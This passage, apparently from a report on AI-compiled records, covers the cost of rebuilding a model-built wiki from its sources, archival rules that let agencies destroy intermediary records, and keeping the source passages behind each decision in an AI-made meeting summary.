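Rebuilding takes a lot of work. One test wiki had 5,825 pages compiled from 3,440 short passages, and each passage required one step to select the pages it affected and another to write the changes. A full rebuild would repeat nearly 7,000 steps before any repairs. The model could also make new mistakes or repeat old ones, and corrections that people typed straight into the pages would disappear. Staff can avoid that loss by filing each correction as a source. Agents' work logs are less reliable than outside documents as a basis for rebuilding, because false guidance may have shaped the actions the logs record.

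Rebuilding also requires the original sources, which official rules often allow agencies to destroy. NARA lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one they used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. The National Archives of Australia says agencies may discard draft transcripts of routine meetings, for example, once the formal minutes have been accepted and filed. For important records, it advises agencies to consider keeping the prompts and source data too. If an agency needs that evidence but can't keep it, the archive suggests asking whether AI is appropriate for the task.

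Privacy and storage costs are among the good reasons to delete recordings and transcripts. But a routine meeting can become important later, as the meeting about refunds did when the manager had to decide on the provider's contract. A compromise would be to keep the passages behind each decision, figure and criticism for as long as the summary, and delete the rest. Readers could then check the claims in the summary, although they couldn't see what the model had left out.
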